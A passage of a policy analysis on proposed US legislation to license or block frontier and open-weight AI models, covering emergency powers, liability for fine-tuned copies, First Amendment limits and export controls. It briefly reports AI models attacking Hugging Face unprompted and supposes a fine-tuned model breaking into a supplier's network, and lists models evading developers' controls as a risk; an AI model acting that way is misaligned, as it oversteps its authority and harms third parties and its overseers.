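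### Emergency powers to stop a release

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would worry open developers most. It would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

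Two consecutive orders could delay publication for 135 days, long enough for a model to lose much of its value. This is still very different from licensing, because a developer may publish unless the secretary acts, and the burden of proof favours release when the evidence is uncertain. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, according to the bill tracker PRIA, prison terms of up to ten years.

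The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the secretary would need to find only that such a risk exists now, not that an attack is close. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might qualify as soon as its developer finished training it. A court might interpret "imminent" more strictly, because Congress presumably included the word for a reason.

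The bill also leaves unclear whether help that an open model already gives counts as publicly available. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that gives the same help with biological weapons as an open model already on the internet. The bill covers only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", which suggests that the company could publish. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than a foundation model. The company would have to rely on the first phrase, though the exclusion might imply that the phrase has a narrower meaning.

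The company's position is weaker on hacking. The definition separately covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and that part has no reference to public availability. An American equivalent of Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore meet the definition even though Kimi's weights were public. The company's best argument would be that its release did not "materially contribute" to a danger that already existed.

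Section 8 would give open developers one protection they lack now. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8, so an agency could no longer use export rules to stop a release on those grounds. The agency could still give other grounds. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, for example, cited a rule about foreign military-intelligence users.

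The power also has a gap, because a developer in the lightest tier does not have to notify anyone before publishing. The secretary might learn of a dangerous open model only when its weights appeared, and an order would be nearly useless by then.

### Other proposals to block dangerous models

The AI Kill Switch Act came out the same week as the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. As with the shutdown duties in earlier bills, the effect on open developers would depend on whether they had to guarantee that a shutdown reached copies they do not control.

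In September a bipartisan group of senators was close to introducing its own bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were debating whether to let the Commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

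A duty of care would raise the same question as SB 1047 about what counts as reasonable care for an open developer. But a federal official would consider the question first, possibly before release. If the official gave a clear answer, this could be better for developers than waiting for a jury's verdict after a disaster. If the official could keep asking for more proof, however, the duty would begin to resemble a licence.

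Safety groups wanted more, and in a letter of 16 September, ARI (2026) and others urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. They also asked for more examination of models before deployment, inside companies as well as outside. They did not mention open models, so they proposed neither an exemption nor stricter treatment for them. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the House's SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill available, which suggests that the senators' negotiations had not yet produced one.

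Anthropic's draft would give the government a much narrower power. Under the leaked text, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the department would then have to ask a judge to block the release.

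This draft fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants to regulate open models out of existence. To block the release of a model's weights, the government would have to prove to a judge, before anyone had used the model, that harm was imminent. Blocking a release might therefore be harder under this draft than under any of the other blocking powers described here.

Safety advocates attacked the draft for much the same reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. The argument is strongest for open models, because a late court order can still shut down a closed service but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic then promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in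 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### One licence and one ban

Of the 2026 bills, the MONITOR Act is the one that would create a true licensing system. Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime for advanced AI models", under which developers would need approval before releasing one. Independent organisations would do the evaluations, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee them. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. But it could reverse that approach for open models, which the administration exempts, since they mention no such exemption in the bill.

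If officials do not respond, a developer can publish its weights under the FRONTIER Act but not under MONITOR. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore hurt open developers under MONITOR even if it never refused anyone, though the delay would hurt closed developers too. Whether an open model could pass at all would depend on how evaluators treated later modifications. It could pass under a worst-case test like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

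The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go beyond licensing. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason argued that it would criminalise some existing AI. If so, it would prohibit closed companies from offering those systems as well as prohibiting their open release, so it is a bad example of regulation leaving the market to closed incumbents.

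### Two claims about the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. They released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a statement from Beyer carried by Targeted News Service. Critics say the bill would require federal permission to publish models and would make developers liable for fine-tuned versions.

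*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes requirements for frontier AI, which would not cover most models. A university publishing a small biology model, for example, has no obvious reason to expect a federal evaluation.

For frontier models, the claim is much closer to the truth. Four features of the draft bear on it, as Hashim and colleagues describe them:

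| Provision | Does it amount to requiring permission? |
|---|---|
| Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment | Yes, if the developer has to wait for them to finish |
| Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Yes, for any model that fails |
| The Commerce secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | No, because the secretary has to act |
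| The secretary can issue emergency orders to halt a model | No, for the same reason |

Hashim and colleagues use the term "licensing" only for MONITOR, but mandatory standards can have the same effect. The critics are exaggerating if they mean that every developer must apply for a permit, but they are right if they mean that a developer could not lawfully publish a frontier model that failed the government's standards.

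The draft's effect on open release would depend largely on whether its standards required safeguards that nobody could remove, which it leaves officials to decide in rules that do not exist yet. It might be better for small developers than MONITOR and FRONTIER in one respect. Government evaluators would test the models, so developers might not have to pay an auditor, though the government could charge them for the tests.

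SAFE also affects training. It would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to developing frontier models. These limits could bind even a developer that never published anything. An open developer trying to catch up with closed rivals might suffer more from a limit on growth than one already ahead, unless CAISI based the limit on a model's absolute level of ability. Hashim and colleagues praise this part of the draft because it could let officials stop fully automated AI research, which is a different purpose from restricting open weights.

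The second claim, about fine-tuned versions, is harder to judge. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. It fits less well when a criminal downloads an open model, retrains it and orders it to attack a hospital, because the model is then doing what its user intended. A victim's lawyer could still argue that the developer's intention is the one that matters.

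In a more likely case, an honest company fine-tunes an open model to run its computer systems, and the altered model breaks into a supplier's network without being told to. Who is liable depends on whether the law still treats the altered model as the original developer's. SB 1047 had numerical tests for this, which transferred responsibility only after very expensive fine-tuning. Hashim and colleagues mention no equivalent in SAFE. The critics have therefore identified a real danger, but the liability rule as described does not by itself make developers liable for every fine-tuned copy.

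The drafters could remove most of the danger by making whoever changes a model liable for harm the change causes. They would also need to decide whether reasonable care should be a defence for developers. Without that defence, liability would weigh more heavily on open developers than SB 1047 would have.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the emergency power would start almost immediately. In between, an open developer could face emergency orders without published standards to follow. Jacobs describes the power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the sponsors promise due process.

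### State laws and support for open developers

Open developers also have a stake in whether federal law overrides state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The Great American draft and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and Hashim and colleagues report that her new version, SAFE and MONITOR would all leave stronger state laws in place. They describe the revised FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

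Governor Newsom's November report on frontier AI recommends independent testing and standards that cover all developers. The July FRONTIER text would probably have prevented California from turning the testing proposal into a new duty aimed at catastrophic risk, but the December bills would allow it. A university below the federal threshold of 10^26 operations might then face a state rule with a much lower threshold or none. However, the report only makes recommendations, and the Legislature would have to decide whom to cover.

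Federal drafts offer open-source developers less help than an exemption or subsidy would. The Great American draft would support people who maintain critical open-source software, which means ordinary software and not necessarily AI models. According to FedScoop, it would also write the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource into law, with data, training and computing for public and private researchers. This would help universities build their own models. The Manhattan Institute has proposed paying or rewarding companies for publishing weights, but none of the provisions described here would do so.

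Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then take control, which improves the prospects of MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act if their sponsors reintroduce them. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about supporting the new FRONTIER text, and SAFE has one Republican sponsor. President Trump could veto any of these bills.

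## Legal and practical limits on controlling published weights

If Congress passed a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, a developer refused permission to publish its weights could argue in court that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. A successful challenge could protect open developers from a harsh licence. The government would also have little power over weights that foreign companies publish or copies that people already hold, so a licence could bind almost no one except American developers.

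### Permission before speech

American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak or publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers now often treat those words as the test for banning publication.

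The government has rarely met that test. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

Mark and Scher distinguish outright bans like these from licensing schemes, which courts sometimes allow if the law contains enough safeguards. They expect a court to treat a licence requirement for publishing weights as a licensing scheme rather than a ban, if it decides that the First Amendment applies to AI models at all.

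### Whether weights are speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and the closest precedents come from a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required a licence to share it, and the State Department refused him one for the program and for a paper describing it. He sued and won, and an appeals court agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs.

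Bernstein's victory in the appeals court set no binding precedent. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the State Department then settled and let Bernstein publish. Two other appeals courts later gave source code some First Amendment protection, but one of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that defeated DVD copy protection, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

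Rozenshtein thinks weights are more like object code, because engineers don't explain ideas to each other by exchanging billions of numbers that none of them can read, and the numbers are mainly used to make a machine do something. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, yet nobody thinks padlocks are speech. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other law professors add that no human writes the weights.

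Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the First Amendment protects model weights. In his view, weights are data rather than instructions, and they encode a vast collection of human speech that people choose with care. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. The Supreme Court protected this kind of editorial judgement in 2024, in a ruling on how social media companies select and arrange their users' posts. Paradis considers it irrelevant that people cannot read raw weights, because they cannot read the etchings on a compact disc either.

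Model weights are not much like a compact disc, because a disc plays back the song that a musician recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody chose. The argument that developers exercise editorial judgement is better, but its strength depends on what the licence tests. If officials refused licences to models that criticised the government, they would be punishing a point of view, and Rozenshtein and his co-authors agree that courts should strike down such a law. A developer expresses much less of a view by leaving a model able to break into a company's network.

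Even if weights are not speech, restricting them may affect their users' First Amendment rights. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects what models produce, partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Rozenshtein accepts that restrictions on weights might violate users' rights if they kept people from using models at all, but he says most people don't need the weights because they use closed models or access models through the cloud.

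This answer works well for someone drafting a letter but badly for academics whose methods require weights. A researcher who publishes an altered copy of Llama to demonstrate a weakness in its safeguards is communicating a scientific finding, much as Bernstein was. Mark and Scher, who doubt that weights are speech, still think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably the algorithms used in training. So a university refused a licence for its weights could probably still publish its paper and training code. Other laboratories could study the method, though few could afford to repeat a large training run.

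### How hard a court would look

The classification matters because it determines how much the government has to prove:

| If a court treats publishing weights as | The government must show | A licence based on tests for weapons and hacking would |
|---|---|---|
| Not speech | A rational reason for the law | Almost certainly survive |
| Conduct with some expression in it | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more restriction than that interest requires | Probably survive |
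| Pure speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law (strict scrutiny) | Survive only with good evidence of danger |

Supporters of licensing cannot count on courts to apply the easier standards. Mark and Scher expect that testing whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon might count as a restriction on content, because testers have to look at what the text says. They think the government could still win, and cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either of the two groups in the case was planning an imminent attack. By that reasoning, a court might accept a serious but uncertain risk that an open model would help terrorists as enough to justify a restriction.

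If an equally dangerous foreign model were already on the internet, developers would have a good argument that banning the American one restricts speech without making anyone safer, and so is not narrowly tailored. The seemingly technical choice of a baseline for measuring marginal risk could therefore decide a constitutional case.

The First Amendment does not give open developers a right to a safety test they can pass. Rozenshtein and his co-authors, writing about an early version of SB 1047, imagine a rule that a model must resist every attempt to make it design a bioweapon. They think the rule would be constitutional even if no developer could meet it, just as a ban on fires in a dry year is constitutional even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. They would expect a court to object if officials rejected applications without reading them or deliberately set standards that nobody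 could meet. The First Amendment therefore protects developers fairly well against officials who set out to end open release, but much less well against officials whose honest safety test happens to have that result.

### What Freedman requires of a licence

Maryland once required a board of censors to approve every film before anyone could show it. A cinema owner named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. He appealed his conviction, and the result was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which allows a government to require films in advance only under these conditions:

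1. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is protected.
2. Within a short, specified period, the censor must either issue the licence or go to court to stop the film.
3. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period possible, and the court must decide promptly.

Maryland met none of these requirements. Its board had no deadline, and in the only reported case that gave the timing, a distributor waited four months for a first court ruling and six for a final ruling in its favor. The U.S. Supreme Court later rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days for the administrative process and did not provide for a prompt court decision. But the Court has left some room for differences between industries, and a frontier model takes longer to examine than a film.

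In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though nobody yet knows whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a court that later decided they were speech could otherwise strike down the whole scheme. Under the three *Freedman* conditions, officials would have a few weeks to test a model, and would then have to approve it or persuade a judge that it is dangerous. If they did neither, the developer could publish.

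Some recent proposals already come close to this, including two that are not licences:

| | Romney bill, 2024 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Anthropic's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to justify the decision? | The government | The government | The government |
| How long could officials hold up a release by themselves? | 90 days for the first review; about nine months with appeals | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Not at all, without a judge |
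| Who has to go to court? | The developer | The developer | The government |

Only Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to court first. The MONITOR Act requires developers to wait for approval, so it would need a short deadline and prompt court review to meet the same standard.

These safeguards would help open developers more than most of the exemptions in the bills, because a slow or understaffed regulator could no longer block a release by doing nothing. A missed deadline would do more harm than it does with films, though, because nobody can recall published weights. The safeguards may also not be compulsory. Mark and Scher note that courts do not require them for content-neutral laws that regulate only the time, place and manner of speech.

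A president would have difficulty creating such a licence without Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme would require new legislation. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

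### The 2025 control that left published weights alone

The Commerce Department has written one general licence requirement for model weights, under export control classification number 4E091, as part of the Biden administration's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), it would have required a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more to any other country. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could have used an exception for most destinations if the recipient stored the weights securely. Officials would have presumed against granting licences for most of the world.

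The rule excluded all published weights because the department had concluded that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one, since a spy would have no reason to steal a model when a better one was free.

An American company could therefore have posted a model's weights for the whole world, but would have needed a licence, or a secure data centre at the other end, to send the same weights privately to a customer in India. The licensing rule would have left companies free to release weights openly and given them a small incentive to do so. It also shows that drafters can control frontier model weights without restricting open developers, if they are willing to accept the risk of open release. The rule was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration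 announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the licence requirement was due to take effect, that it would rescind the framework.

The second exclusion would be useful in a domestic licence. If a law exempted any model less capable than the best one already published anywhere, almost every university and nonprofit model would be exempt, and so would an American company trying to catch up with Chinese open models. The exemption would widen automatically as open models improved, but one reckless release abroad would then let every domestic developer match it without a licence.

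### From a foreign developer to a private computer

Export controls can still reduce the risks of open models after publication, Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues, but only at the right chokepoints. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that an American authority would have refused to license. The weights then pass through several hands, and the government has less power at some points than at others:

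| Where the weights are | What the United States could do | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer | Impose sanctions or restrict its supply of American chips | The decision to publish |
| Hosting site | Order an American site to remove the files | Foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| US cloud company | Forbid it to run the model, or require checks on customers | Clouds in other countries |
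| Private computer | Punish illegal use that investigators discover | Nearly all private copies |

An American licence does not bind a company in Beijing that has no need to apply for one. The United States can penalise that company for publishing. The 2025 framework went as far as asserting jurisdiction over closed models trained anywhere in the world on controlled chips, but Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would all know of the claim or submit to it. China's draft export controls could prevent some releases, though the Chinese government would decide which ones.

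Hugging Face, where most developers publish weights, is an American company and would obey an order to take a model down. This would stop casual users and make it harder for businesses to adopt the model, but it would not stop determined users, who reposted Meta's LLaMA within a week. If Congress also punished Americans for downloading from foreign sites, the law would invite another constitutional challenge. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it, because the law burdened the addressee's right to receive it.

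For the largest models, the cloud company is probably the best point of control. Hardly anyone owns the 18 or more GPUs that Kimi K3 needs, so most users would rent them from a cloud company, for about $36 an hour at the earlier price of $2 an hour per GPU. That company could check who its users are and watch for signs of an attack. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that policymakers have concentrated too much on chips and should pay more attention to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. But a criminal can rent GPUs in another country, and a company that closely watched customers' private work would remove one of the main reasons hospitals and banks choose open models.

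Once someone runs a model on their own machine, the government can act only if it finds out. It could make possession a crime, and the Center for AI Policy's model bill came close to doing so for unlicensed users. But enforcing such a law would require searching private computers for model files, which few people would tolerate.

Congress may prefer to regulate the businesses that use published models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, and it warns that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. A government can enforce rules like these because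 contractors have to answer its questions. The rules would do little to stop criminals from using the models, but the report treats the models mainly as a danger to the businesses that depend on them. A licence that made American open models harder to release would also be hard to reconcile with the recommendation to build them up.

### Would a national licence stop only Americans?

Critics argue from these gaps that a licence would end open development in the United States, Americans would switch to Chinese models, and the danger would remain. Just Security made this case against export controls on open models, arguing that they would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, "destroying the core of open access", and would probably weaken American developers without effectively reducing foreign risks. A later Just Security article accepted that controls may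 buy time but doubted that they can decide who leads in AI when developers on every continent share and adapt models.

The argument holds when an equally dangerous foreign model is already public. It is much weaker when the American model is ahead, since refusing a licence then gives defenders some months to prepare. A sensible law would end the refusal once a comparable model was public, because after that it would only hold back the American developer. The argument also assumes that licensing would end open development at home, but it would do so only for models above the threshold, and only if none of them could meet the licence's conditions.

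Doubts about enforcement predate the Chinese models. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that "non-proliferation", the idea that only licensed companies should build the most advanced models, could not be enforced and would benefit only incumbents. An unenforceable law can still hurt competition if some organizations obey it and others don't. Meta and a university would obey a licensing law because they have lawyers, offices and reputations, while a ransomware gang would ignore it. The objection is therefore a fair warning about who bears the burden, but it does not establish that licensing is useless, because a gang cannot train a frontier model and has to wait for a law-abiding company, or a foreign one, to publish one.

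Neel Guha and others raised a different problem in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). Regulators may not be able to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test that different officials would apply consistently. A single AI regulator could also overlap with agencies that already have authority over AI. Guha and others preferred outside audits and reports of harmful incidents, which would let the government learn about risks without greatly expanding its own capacity. Carpenter (2024) found similar difficulties in applying drug-style approval to frontier AI, including defining the product and dealing with harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

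Testing has improved since then, and an official could now define dangerous hacking ability by results on simulated networks like those used to test Kimi K3. The objection remains strong for biology, where the tests are less direct. The product is also harder to define for an open model, because the version that matters may be a modified one that someone else makes later.

Supporters of licensing say the problem of foreign models can be addressed by controlling large-scale computing as well as publication. They would license the large training runs that produce frontier models and require cloud companies to know who is running them. This would work well inside the United States, where training at 10^26 operations takes a large data centre that is difficult to hide. It would affect foreign developers only to the extent that they depend on American chips or clouds. Licensing training runs,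 like any licensing of model development, could also bind universities that never meant to publish their weights.

The other answer to the substitution argument is an international agreement. A Lawfare article rejects as a fallacy the premise that the United States cannot regulate AI at home because China will not. Another Lawfare article says China's promotion of AI as a global public good is coming into conflict with the danger of more capable models. Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry, since Chinese companies and hospitals are exposed to the same attacks. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a common test before open release, the substitution argument would lose most of its force, because nearly all the leading open models come from developers in the two countries.

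An agreement would need a way to check compliance, and it could fail if one capable developer elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, stayed outside it. It would also remove the protection that foreign competition now gives open developers. An American regulator who refuses to license an open model has to explain what the refusal achieves when people can download a Chinese equivalent. Under a joint regime with China, the regulator would no longer have to explain this, and a test that open models could not pass would shut them out of both countries.
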